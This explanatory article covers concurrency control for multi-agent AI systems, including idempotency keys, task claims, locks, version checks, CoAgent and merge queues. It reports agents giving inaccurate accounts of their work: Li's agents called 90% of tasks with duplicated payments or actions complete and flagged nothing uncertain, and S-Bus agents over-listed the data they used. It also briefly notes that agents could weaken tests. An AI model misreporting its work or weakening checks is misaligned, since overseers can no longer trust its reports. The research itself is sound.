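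Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the company's API can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a reused key as a new request. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest gap between two attempts must be shorter than the time the service keeps keys, and that nothing normally checks this. An agent could exceed 24 hours by pausing on Friday for a manager's approval and resuming on Monday.

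### Keys that survive a restart

An ordinary program can retry by resending a stored request, but a restarted agent may write a new one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number and makes the transfer, but crashes at the next step. The software restores it to a checkpoint saved before the payment. The restored agent has no trace of the payment in its context, so it pays again under a new reference number, which the bank treats as a new transfer. Duplicates occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without. The test was small, but a better model would have the same problem unless it was informed of the first payment.

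One response is to calculate the key from the request, so that the same request always produces the same key. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving keys from an operation's inputs. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, the contents and a time slot. This works when one running instance resends an unchanged request within the same slot. A replacement instance would probably have a different ID, which would change the key. It might also change the key by writing "lamp return" where the original wrote "refund for returned lamp".

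Keys calculated from a request's contents can also match when they should not. If the customer returns a second lamp, the company owes another $40 refund on the same payment. The second request may have the same contents as the first, in which case the service treats it as a repeat and does not issue the second refund.

Taking the key from the task avoids both errors. Suppose the company's system gives the first return the number 812, and every instance that handles it must use the key "return-812-refund". A restarted instance and a second instance then use the same key, while the second lamp has its own return number and so a different key. Google's *Request identification* lists safe retries, auditing and removing duplicates from parallel processes among the uses of such identifiers. The task number must be stored outside the agent's context, because restoring a checkpoint can erase anything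 added to the context since then.

If a second instance sends the right key with a new description, a service that fingerprints the whole request will reject it. The customer is not paid twice, but the agent may get stuck on the error. The software can prevent this by storing the original request and resending it unchanged. Jena and colleagues' draft also lets a service fingerprint only selected fields, such as the payment and the amount. A key can't prevent a double payment if an employee registers the same return twice, as 812 and 815, because the system treats them as separate tasks.

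Letting the model choose the key is also risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models did after a timeout when a valid key was available. Some prompts also displayed a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered four simple tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so the rates may not carry over to other settings. Software can remove the choice by attaching the key itself.

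### How often agents duplicate actions

Li tested nine models for duplicated actions across 25,930 runs. The agents used simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work, and Li inserted faults at chosen points. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, including those an agent later reversed. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate after each fault. It omits one model that completed only part of the tests.

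| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeds but the reply is lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeds but the service reports an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request is delayed and takes effect later | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models usually checked whether a request had gone through before retrying it. This prevented duplicates when only the reply was missing, but when the request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they sent it again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request still caused a duplicate. On services that offered no way to check, frontier models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of the faulty runs, and the duplicate rate was 13%, compared with about 30% for other non-idempotent actions.

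Keys made a much larger difference. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs without further help, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the second, such as by adding "-retry1". Many services don't offer keys, though. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found a checkout protocol that requires a key from ordinary web programs but not from agents connecting through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools.

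The software around a model can cause duplicates too. When Li added a layer that automatically retried failed requests, the share of runs that completed the task exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The layer repeated requests before any error reached the model, so a record of the model's own tool calls would show one request where the service received two. An investigator with only that record might blame the service for a fault caused by the operator's retry settings.

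The agents' own reports usually did not reveal the duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 runs in Li's main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so a manager relying on its report would have had no reason to check.

These rates describe what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur in real services. Each run involved a single agent. The rates may also understate duplication in ordinary use, because Li's instructions told agents to do everything exactly once. Removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

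### Instances that make the same choice

Agents can duplicate actions even when every request and reply arrives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early version of an experiment in which 30 agents started at the same time and worked together on a game. Eighteen of them decided to create a branch, a separate line of changes in the repository, named "mvp-game-loop".

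In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Most of the requests were probably repeated attempts to submit the same jobs. Requesting more often is a sensible strategy for one agent, but all of them did it and flooded the queue.

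Anthropic attributes this similarity to the fact that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context. When all three are the same, every instance draws its next step from the same probability distribution. Random sampling adds some variety, but if one name is much more probable than the others, most instances will choose it.

This also limits the value of asking more instances to check a decision. Suppose a reviewer misses the fault in 10% of cases. Five reviewers would all miss it in one case in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed on the same cases, and adding more such reviewers wouldn't lower that rate. Instances of one model fall between these extremes, and Anthropic warns that a bad decision by one agent is likely to recur in many others.

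Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably won't all run on Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. This may apply to agents working on one codebase, since they see the same code and the same missing features.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run of a programming task in which three agents started from the same code. An advisor agent had proposed a different job for each, but the experimenters withheld the proposals. All three wrote code to decode the same kind of text, and none improved the program's score. In the experiment's two other runs, agents without assignments also converged on a single feature. These examples don't measure how often this happens, but they suggest that agents need to be given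 different assignments for their work to vary.

### Claiming a task

When nobody assigns tasks, agents need a way to claim them. *Stateless Language Agents* also describes two agents in the CORAL system that built the same two features within 13 minutes. After the first duplication, one agent posted a note claiming the next feature. The other agent had checked the notes before the claim was posted and did not check again, so it built the feature too.

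An *atomic claim* closes this gap by combining the check and the claim in one operation that only one agent can complete. In a database, each task can have a row with an empty "owner" field. To claim return 812, an instance tells the database to enter its name as owner only if the field is still empty. The database applies such changes to a row one at a time, so the first instance changes one row and gets the task, while the next changes none and must look for other work. Files also work, because an agent can tell the operating system to create a file only if no file of that name exists. The agents that built a C compiler for Anthropic claimed tasks through files in a shared repository.

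*When Two Agents Share a Tool*, from tianpan.co, points out that telling agents to check first whether anyone else is working on a task is not enough, because it leaves them open to check-then-act faults.

A claim prevents simultaneous work but doesn't stop an agent from redoing a task that another agent finished earlier. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 simple programs choosing from a shared pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated finished tasks. Exclusive claims reduced this only to 64%, because programs released their claims on finishing and others then picked up the same tasks. Adding a shared record of finished tasks eliminated the repetition. The simulated programs were not language models and always followed the rules. Real agents may do worse, especially because Sarkar's system doesn't force them to respect claims.

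If an agent crashes after claiming a task, its claim could block the task forever. Sarkar's system therefore uses *leases*, which are claims that expire unless the agent extends them while it works. A short lease frees an abandoned task quickly, but it may also expire while a slow agent is still working, which lets a second agent claim the same task.

An expired claim also doesn't show how far the previous agent got. If the first agent to claim return 812 sent the refund and then crashed, the next agent finds an unfinished task and no record of the payment. It can safely send the request again if it uses the same idempotency key and the service still has that key stored.

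## Locks, version checks and repair on live systems

Claims and idempotency keys stop agents from doing the same job twice, but agents with different jobs may still have to change the same data. Databases handle this either by making one writer wait or by rejecting a write if the data it was based on has since changed. How much time or work either method wastes depends on how long the agents spend reasoning and how much data they read.

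### Two-phase locking

A *lock* is a claim on a resource that makes others wait until its holder releases it. Databases usually have shared locks, which let several transactions read an item at once, and exclusive locks, which let one transaction write the item while all others wait.

Locking each item only while using it is not enough to keep data consistent. In their 1976 paper, Eswaran and colleagues gave an example with two values, A and B, that must always be equal. One transaction adds 100 to each, and another doubles each. Suppose both values start at 100.

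| Step | Action | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adding transaction locks A, adds 100 and releases A | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | The doubling transaction locks A and B, doubles both and releases them | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | The adding transaction locks B, adds 100 and releases B | 400 | 300 |

A and B now differ, even though every change happened under a lock. *Two-phase locking* prevents this by forbidding a transaction from taking another lock once it has released any. Each transaction therefore has a growing phase, in which it takes locks, and a shrinking phase, in which it releases them. The adding transaction must lock B before it releases A, so the doubling transaction cannot lock B in between. Both values end at 400 or both at 300, depending on which transaction goes first.

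Eswaran and colleagues proved that if all transactions lock every item before using it and follow the two-phase rule, the result always matches running them one at a time in some order. They also proved that a transaction that breaks these rules can clash with one that obeys them. They recommended holding the locks on changed items until the transaction ends, because undoing it may go wrong once others have used its changes.

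With two-phase locking, the to-do list example would go as follows:

1. Both instances take a shared lock on the file and read it.
2. Each asks for an exclusive lock so that it can write, and must wait for the other to give up its shared lock. Neither can continue. This is a *deadlock*.
3. The software detects the deadlock, cancels Ben's instance and releases its lock.
4. Ana's instance saves the file and releases its lock.
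5. Ben's instance starts again, reads the new version and adds its item.

All four items survive, but Ben's instance has to do its thinking twice.

Locking only during each tool call would avoid the deadlock but would not protect the file. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents working on the same retail orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Locks on single calls left 4.91 rule violations per run, against 4.97 with no coordination. The conflicts arise between calls, while an agent is planning. Locks held for the whole task prevented every violation but made agents wait.

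### Optimistic concurrency control

*Optimistic concurrency control*, which Kung and Robinson introduced in 1981, uses no locks while a transaction is working and looks for clashes at the end:

1. The transaction reads what it needs, and the software records the version of each item.
2. Its writes go into a private buffer that nobody else can see.
3. When it finishes, the software checks whether anyone has changed an item that it read.
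4. If nobody has, the software publishes all its writes at once. Otherwise it discards them, and the transaction starts over.

Step 3 is a *version check*. Ben's instance would have submitted a list based on version 1, and the software would have refused the list because the file was already at version 2. The instance would then have had to read the file again.

The check has to cover everything the agent read. In the earlier example of the renamed function, agent A wrote a new file that nobody else had touched, so a check on that file alone would have found nothing wrong. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that accepts a write only if every file the agent has read is still at the version it saw. When STORM rejects a write, it sends the agent the current text, a list of what changed and the names of any other outdated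 files, so the agent can often correct its edit without starting over. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's work.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python repositories where agents had to write missing code. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46.2% of all tests with STORM. Without STORM, they passed 24.0% when they were only instructed to stay out of one another's files, and a single agent passed 20.7%. With two other models, STORM also passed more tests in total than a single agent, but its average score per repository was slightly lower. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from large repositories with many tests. STORM's agents also left comments explaining their edits, so the version check may not account for the whole gain.

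Version checks work poorly when many agents write to one item. In a test reported in *S-Bus*, the server rejected 85.6% of attempts when 16 agents shared an item. If attempts failed independently at that rate, an agent would have a 54% chance of succeeding within five tries and would need 20 tries to reach 95%. Conflicts that come in bursts would make this worse.

### Leases and fencing tokens

A lock can expire, like the leases in Sarkar's system, but then an instance may go on working after its lease has run out. Kleppmann (2016) described the danger in a critique of Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database. Here is the same problem with two agents updating a price list:

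| Time | Event | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Instance A takes a ten-minute lease and reads the list | 33 |
| 2 min | A pauses until a manager approves its changes | |
| 10 min | A's lease expires | |
| 11 min | Instance B takes the lease and reads the list | 34 |
| 13 min | B saves new prices | 34 |
| 15 min | The manager approves, and A tries to save its version | 33 |

If the store accepts A's version, B's prices disappear. A's context doesn't show that the lease has expired unless the software adds a message.

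A *fencing token* is a number that goes up each time an agent takes the lease. The holder sends it with every write, and the store rejects any write whose token is lower than one it has already processed. For example, once the store has processed a write with token 34, it rejects any write from the previous holder, whose token is 33.

Even if A checks its lease just before saving, the lease could expire before the write reaches the store, because A might pause after the check or the network might delay the write. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. The store has to do the checking because only it can determine the order in which writes arrived.

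Kleppmann recommends requiring tokens on every access, including reads. If A's delayed write had arrived at 12 minutes, after B had read the list but before B saved anything, a store that checked tokens only on writes would have accepted it, and B would then have erased A's changes. A store that had recorded token 34 when B read the list would have refused A's write.

Such long pauses are unusual in ordinary programs but normal for agents. Tokens can also help with attribution. If the lock service records which instance received token 33, the operator can trace the rejected write to that instance.

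### Cursor's experiments

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried locks and version checks while developing a system in which many agents would build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal status that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

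Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. The follow-up, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports the throughput as that of one to three agents. It adds that more detailed prompts did not help, and that agents rarely used a tool that let them wait for another agent to finish.

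Cursor then switched to version checks, which let agents read the file freely but stopped them from saving changes based on an old version. According to Lin, this reduced the overhead but did not remove the confusion. Agents kept choosing small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the project.

Cursor eventually adopted a design that divides the roles. A root planner manages the whole assignment and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker receives a single task, makes changes in its own copy of the repository and reports to the planner that requested the work. The system reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Cursor also dropped an agent that had checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors because, under that rule, many agents would rush to fix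 the same small mistake and get in each other's way.

Cursor made these observations during development, while also changing the models, prompts and roles, so they do not isolate the effect of locking. Much of the trouble also came from having the agents manage the locks themselves. Yang and colleagues argue that managing locks explicitly is far harder for a model than working in a system that enforces them automatically. If software took and released the locks around an agent's work, none would be forgotten. Agents would still have to wait, though, because a lock must stay in place while the agent holding it reasons.

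### Why both methods are expensive for agents

Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why locks and version checks work poorly for agents. The first is that inference is slow, so an agent may have to hold a lock for minutes. With version checks, no agent waits, but one whose change is rejected may have to repeat minutes of inference.

Agents read broadly, which makes locks and version checks more disruptive. Under two-phase locking, an agent that has searched a whole repository would block others from changing any file in it. Under a version check, a change to any of those files would invalidate the agent's work. Many of these conflicts are harmless, like the update to the snapshot's audit field, but ordinary locks and version checks treat them the same as serious ones.

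Live systems often cannot be copied or rolled back. Optimistic concurrency control keeps unfinished changes in a private buffer, but an agent repairing a cluster has to apply a change to the real machines to see whether it works. Locking needs no buffer, but breaking a deadlock means cancelling one agent and undoing what it has already done, and a cluster has no general undo command.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, measured lower costs when comparing uncoordinated agents with two protected versions in 1,800 sessions using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version checks, agents used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process) on one workload and showed no clear difference on the others. Locking raised costs by a factor of at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude. Khan contrasts this with the commonly assumed tenfold penalty.

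The size of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. In Khan's model, an agent reads some data, generates a response and writes the result, so a rejection wastes one response. Lyu and colleagues' agents take many steps before they finish, and a rejection can waste all that work. Version checks therefore probably waste little work when operators can divide tasks into short operations.

### How CoAgent orders and repairs agents' work

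Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which lets agents work at the same time and relies on them to correct any errors that conflicts cause. CoAgent passes every tool call through software that tracks what each agent reads and writes. When one agent changes something that another has read, the software can add a notice to the second agent's context before its next step.

Notices alone could keep agents busy forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent A must set x to half of y, and agent B must set y to half of x. The correct result is x = 4 and y = 2 if A goes first, or x = 2 and y = 4 if B goes first.

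Now suppose that both agents start together and each receives a notice whenever the other changes its value:

| Round | What A does | What B does | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads y = 8, sets x to 4 | Reads x = 8, sets y to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Learns that y = 4, sets x to 2 | Learns that x = 4, sets y to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Learns that y = 2, sets x to 1 | Learns that x = 2, sets y to 1 | 1 | 1 |

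Each correction makes the other agent's value wrong again. The agents could stop only if x were half of y and y were half of x, which is true only when both are zero. Repeated halving approaches zero but never reaches it. Database researchers call such endless activity without progress a *livelock*.

CoAgent prevents it by giving each agent a rank at launch and sending notices only from lower ranks to higher ones. Suppose A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. Both read 8 and write 4, as before. B then receives notice that x is now 4 and changes y to 2. A receives no notice about y because B has the higher rank. The agents stop with x at 4 and y at 2, the same result as if A had finished before B started.

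The order also determines what agents see. A read returns the result of applying, in rank order, all writes made so far by the reader and the agents ranked before it. If B had already changed y when A first read it, A would still have seen 8. CoAgent can serve such *filtered reads* from saved copies or from recorded results of earlier queries. If it can do neither, it temporarily undoes the writes of later-ranked agents.

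Writes take effect immediately, so they can land in the wrong order. Suppose a product costs $100. The agent ranked second raises the price by 10%, to $110, and then the agent ranked first adds a $20 surcharge. The price is now $130, but in rank order it would be $132. CoAgent reverses the increase, adds the surcharge to the original $100, and then has the increase reapplied to the $120. If the second agent had set the price to a fixed $150, CoAgent would record the surcharge but leave the price at $150, because in rank order the fixed price would have overwritten the surcharge.

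CoAgent reverses a write with a *compensating action*, a new action that cancels the effect of the earlier one. Every reversible tool must come with such an action, and before the tool changes anything, it saves the information that action will need. For example, a tool that increases the running copies of a program from three to five must first record that there were three, and a tool that deletes a database must first save a full copy of its contents.

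A compensating action restores the data but cannot undo what happened in the meantime. A customer may have bought the product at $110 before CoAgent reversed the increase. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Atomix, which also reverses changes after outsiders may have seen them.

### Evaluation on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues chose five simulated office tasks and five repair tasks on a live Kubernetes cluster. They wrote a conflicting task for each one, then ran every pair ten times under each method, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

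| Method | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 13% of runs passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborted attempts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Correctness within 5% of serial |

The 1.5× speedup without coordination is close to the most any method could achieve here, because a run lasts at least as long as its slower task. CoAgent kept most of that speedup. Locking and version checks made the results much more reliable but barely increased speed, so an operator could have saved tokens by running the agents one after the other.

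The clash over the trial deployment was one of the ten workloads. Running the agents in turn took 50.2 seconds. With locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, the trial's agent had to start again, and the run took 53.1 seconds. The version check discarded about 32 seconds of that agent's work, and the run took 63.7 seconds. With CoAgent, the agent received a notice that the image had changed, read the image again and corrected that one setting. The run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the uncoordinated run that ended with the bad image.

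These deliberate conflicts are the worst case for locking and version checks. Agents that rarely touch the same data would deadlock and abort less often. Each workload also had only two agents. In a larger group, an agent near the end of the order could receive notices from every agent before it, and it cannot safely finish until those agents have stopped making changes. The results do not show how much speed would remain with ten or a hundred agents.

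### What CoAgent takes for granted

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state matches the order chosen at launch, provided several assumptions hold. Each agent must be able to succeed when it works alone, act only through registered tools that declare what they read and write, and take in every notice before its next action.

Ordinary shell commands can touch almost anything, so they do not meet the requirement for declared tools, and CoAgent does not let working agents run them directly. A separate agent, the ToolSmith, inspects the system and writes restricted tools and their inverses on request. In a test on 71 cluster tasks, the ToolSmith produced 25 tools. Agents using them solved 63 tasks, while agents with free use of the shell solved 45. If the ToolSmith leaves an item out of a tool's declaration, CoAgent will not send notices about that item.

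The most demanding assumption is that a notified agent can recognise whether the change affects its plan, and then correct every action that depended on the old value and no others. In five of the 100 CoAgent runs, the agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make this mistake less often. An operator would still be relying on the agent's judgement, whereas a lock or a complete version check applies a fixed rule. After such a mistake, a record of the notice would at least show that the agent had the correct information, so a missing update was not the cause.

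The proof also does not establish which order is best. In the halving example, x ends at 4 under one order and at 2 under the other, and CoAgent treats both as correct. When the agents work for different people, whoever sets the launch order may decide which of them gets the better result.

### Payments and emails

Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has still read the original. CoAgent requires tools for such actions to be labeled as irreversible. It blocks them until every earlier agent in the order has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. By then, no earlier agent can change the data on which the action depends.

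Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of delay in Atomix on 500 cases in which an agent tried to send an email as part of a task that later failed or became invalid. A system that relied only on compensating actions sent 400 of the emails. Atomix, which held each email until the task was ready to complete, sent none. It also delivered all 500 emails in a second set of cases where sending was correct.

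The protection depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. Even with correct labels, Atomix cannot ensure that several outside actions all succeed or all fail. If a task sends a payment and then an email, the payment may go through before the email service fails. Atomix records which action succeeded so that a person can deal with the rest.

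### Knowing what an agent relied on

Version checks and notices both need a list of the data behind an agent's decision. The simplest way to get one is to ask the agent, but its answer may be wrong. In *S-Bus*, a May 2026 paper by Khan, agents listed the shared items they said they used at each step. An AI judge found that they had not used 32% of the items they listed, and a human judge put the figure at 49%. Each unused item can cause an unnecessary rejection.

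In the software described in the paper, the server automatically records each item an agent fetches over the web, along with the item's version. When the agent tries to save its own work, the server compares every recorded version with the current one and rejects the write if another item has changed.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents read a database description that specifies PostgreSQL, and a third then changes it to SQLite. The first two are writing different documents, so a check on those documents alone would accept both writes. The server checks its log, finds that both agents read the old description, and sends them back to read the new one.

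In the same step, a fetch accompanied 26.1% of agents' references to shared items, and Lyu and colleagues count the other 74% as missed reads. This log may still cover those reads, because an agent can fetch an item at step 5 and use it from its context at step 12, and the log still holds the version from step 5. Over the whole session, the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. The paper is not entirely consistent, though, because it describes the 26.1% measurement as excluding items fetched earlier in the session, which would be hard to reconcile with the 99.8% figure.

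Agents over-report, but this does not support the conclusion in *S-Bus* that the log covers less than 70% of what they really used. If the log contains nearly everything an agent lists, it also contains nearly all the listed items that the agent did use, however many unused items are on the list. The figures do not show how often agents rely on something they neither list nor fetch through the server, such as a fact in another agent's message.

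The software's check blocked writes based on outdated information in an experiment where groups of four agents planned data systems, each writing one part and reading the others. With the check off, 590 of 639 saved changes came from agents that had read an outdated version of another part. With it on, none of the 638 saved changes did. The experiment did not measure whether the 590 changes made the plans worse.

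Up-to-date information also did not ensure that agents agreed. In another experiment, several agents wrote to a single shared item, and the final text contradicted itself in 85.6% of runs without the check and in all runs with it. Without the check, agents overwrote one another's contributions, which sometimes removed a contradiction by accident. The check preserved every contribution, including contradictory ones.

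## Separate copies and merging

Locks and version checks are designed for agents that change the same copy of the data. When programmers work together, each usually changes a private copy instead, and they combine the copies later. Operators can set up agents to do the same, so that no agent waits while another reasons and nobody sees half-finished work. Conflicts then come up when the copies are merged, and some go unnoticed.

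### Branches, worktrees and containers

Most software projects keep their repository in Git, a program that records every saved version and can merge copies. A *branch* is a separate line of changes that starts from one of those versions. Branches alone don't keep agents apart, because two agents working in one folder still share the same files. A *worktree* is an extra folder, linked to the same repository, with its own branch loaded. A *container* separates agents further by giving each one its own file system, installed programs and running processes.

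*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that creates a new branch and worktree for each task. The software builds the branch name from the chat's ID and the time, so agents cannot all choose the same name, as 18 of Anthropic's agents did with "mvp-game-loop". The assistant still holds a lock while it merges, because the steps of two simultaneous merges could get mixed up, but not during the minutes an agent spends reasoning. If the folder has no Git repository, the assistant works directly on the user's files, so an operator who relies on isolation has to check that it is in place.

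Instances in separate worktrees may still share a test database, a login or a network port. Meiklejohn's two instances had separate folders, but both numbered their migration 267. Instances on one computer also share its hardware. Martin reports that Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents on a single machine because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

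### What Git detects and what it misses

To merge two branches, Git compares each branch's latest version of a file with the *base*, the last version the branches had in common. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same or directly adjacent lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to whoever is merging.

Comparing both lists with the base, the version the two instances started from, would have saved Ana's to-do item, "renew the security certificate". Nobody can tell from the two finished lists alone whether Ben's instance deleted that item or never had it. The base contains neither new item, so both must be additions. Git would report a conflict because both instances added a line in the same place, and Ana's item would disappear only if someone removed it while resolving the conflict.

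Git compares text, not what the text does. Suppose a shop's program has a function called "total" that adds up an order, and two instances start from the same version:

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rename "total" to "order_total" | Add printed receipts |
| Changes | Renames the function and every existing call to it | Creates a new file that calls "total" |
| Tests on the branch | Pass | Pass |

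The branches changed different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But the merged program calls a function that no longer exists. This is a *semantic conflict*, in which changes merge cleanly as text but do not work together. In some programming languages the build would fail at once, but a Python program would fail only when it tried to print a receipt.

Some semantic conflicts produce no error message. If one branch changes "total" to include sales tax while another adds the tax on the receipt, the merged program runs normally but charges the tax twice.

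The renamed function is a case of write skew, because each instance relied on something that the other then changed. Git can detect two writes to the same lines, but it doesn't record what each instance read. It also finds conflicts only at the merge, and Yang and colleagues point out that by then agents have already run expensive inference based on incompatible assumptions.

### Merge queues

Testing each branch separately cannot reveal the broken receipt, because neither branch contains both changes. A *merge queue* tests them together. It takes one change at a time:

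1. The software merges the change with the latest version of the main branch in a temporary copy.
2. It runs the project's tests on that copy.
3. If the tests pass, the copy becomes the new main branch. If they fail, the main branch stays as it was and the change goes back to its author.

If the renaming is merged first, the software tests the receipt code against the renamed function. The call fails, and the second instance receives the error. This resembles optimistic concurrency control, with tests replacing the version check. It lets through harmless overlaps that a version check would reject, but it catches only faults that the tests cover. If no test prints a receipt, the broken call reaches the main branch. An agent with edit access to the tests could also weaken them.

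Merge queues limit how fast a project can accept changes. If the tests take ten minutes and the software handles one change at a time, it can merge at most six changes an hour. Cursor's agents produced about 1,000 commits an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each. Testing several changes as a batch is faster, but one faulty change makes the whole batch fail. If each change fails independently with probability p, a batch of n changes passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, a batch of ten changes has a 60% chance of passing, and a batch of twenty has a 36% chance. After a failure, the software has to split the batch and test the parts.

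Running all these tests also costs money. *Astra vs. The Boys*, an account by the makers of the programming library Effect, describes how a contributor set agents to look for bugs and the project received 207 pull requests in three days. The pull requests exhausted the project's quota of test machines at GitHub, and the maintainers still had to decide which to merge.

### Replicated data types

A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, is a form of data designed so that any two copies can be merged automatically. Shapiro, Preguiça, Baquero and Zawirski introduced the name in 2011. In one common kind, the rule m for merging copies must satisfy three equations:

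m(a, b) = m(b, a)

m(a, m(b, c)) = m(m(a, b), c)

m(a, a) = a

Merging must be commutative and associative, so that the order and grouping of merges make no difference. It must also be idempotent, so that merging the same copy twice has no further effect. Changes may only add information, so that a later merge cannot undo them. Under these conditions, copies that have received the same changes are always identical.

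Suppose two agents count the files they have converted. A single shared number would not work, because if both copies went from 10 to 11, nobody could tell whether the total should be 11 or 12. A CRDT instead keeps a separate tally for each agent:

| | Agent A's tally | Agent B's tally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's copy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B's copy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After merging | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The merge takes the larger number in each column, so repeating it still gives five.

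A to-do list can work in a similar way if the merge keeps every item found in either copy. Ana's and Ben's additions would then both survive without a conflict. However, an item deleted from one copy would return from the other. One solution is to give every addition a unique tag and keep a list of the deleted tags.

CRDTs guarantee that copies agree, but the result they agree on can still be wrong. In the earlier backup example, one agent deletes Monday's backup from its copy of the list and another deletes Tuesday's. After a correct merge, every copy shows both deletions and no backup is left. Some CRDTs discard updates by design, keeping only the value with the latest timestamp. A CRDT for text can preserve every character two agents type, but the new receipt code would still call the function by its old name. The method therefore suits tallies, notes and collections of independent items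 better than program code.

### How well separate copies work

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment called CAID as evidence that isolation matters. The original paper, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), describes a manager agent that divides a programming project among several "engineer" agents. The manager first maps which parts depend on which, and assigns a part only after everything it depends on has been merged. Each engineer works in its own worktree and runs the relevant tests before submitting a change. If the change conflicts with the main branch, that engineer fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

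They used two benchmarks. PaperBench asks agents to write code that reproduces the main contributions of a research paper, and another language model grades the code. Commit0-Lite asks them to fill in Python libraries so that the libraries pass existing tests. CAID had two engineers on the first benchmark and four on the second. For comparison, Geng and Neubig also put all the engineers in one workspace, where the manager gave them different files and told them not to interfere with each other. The scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

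| Set-up | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents, one workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, agents sharing one workspace did slightly worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig attribute this to the task, in which agents start from a paper rather than a set of files, so the manager has to work out how to divide the project. Commit0-Lite comes with a file structure, and instructions alone helped somewhat there. On PaperBench, the agents sharing a workspace took an average of 190 steps, against 168 for those with worktrees, so their lower score was not due to doing less work.

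CAID's advantage over a single agent on PaperBench does not seem to come from extra work. The single agent took only 67 steps, but when Geng and Neubig raised its limit from 100 steps to 200, its score fell slightly. Two other models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 4.7, also scored higher with CAID than alone on both benchmarks.

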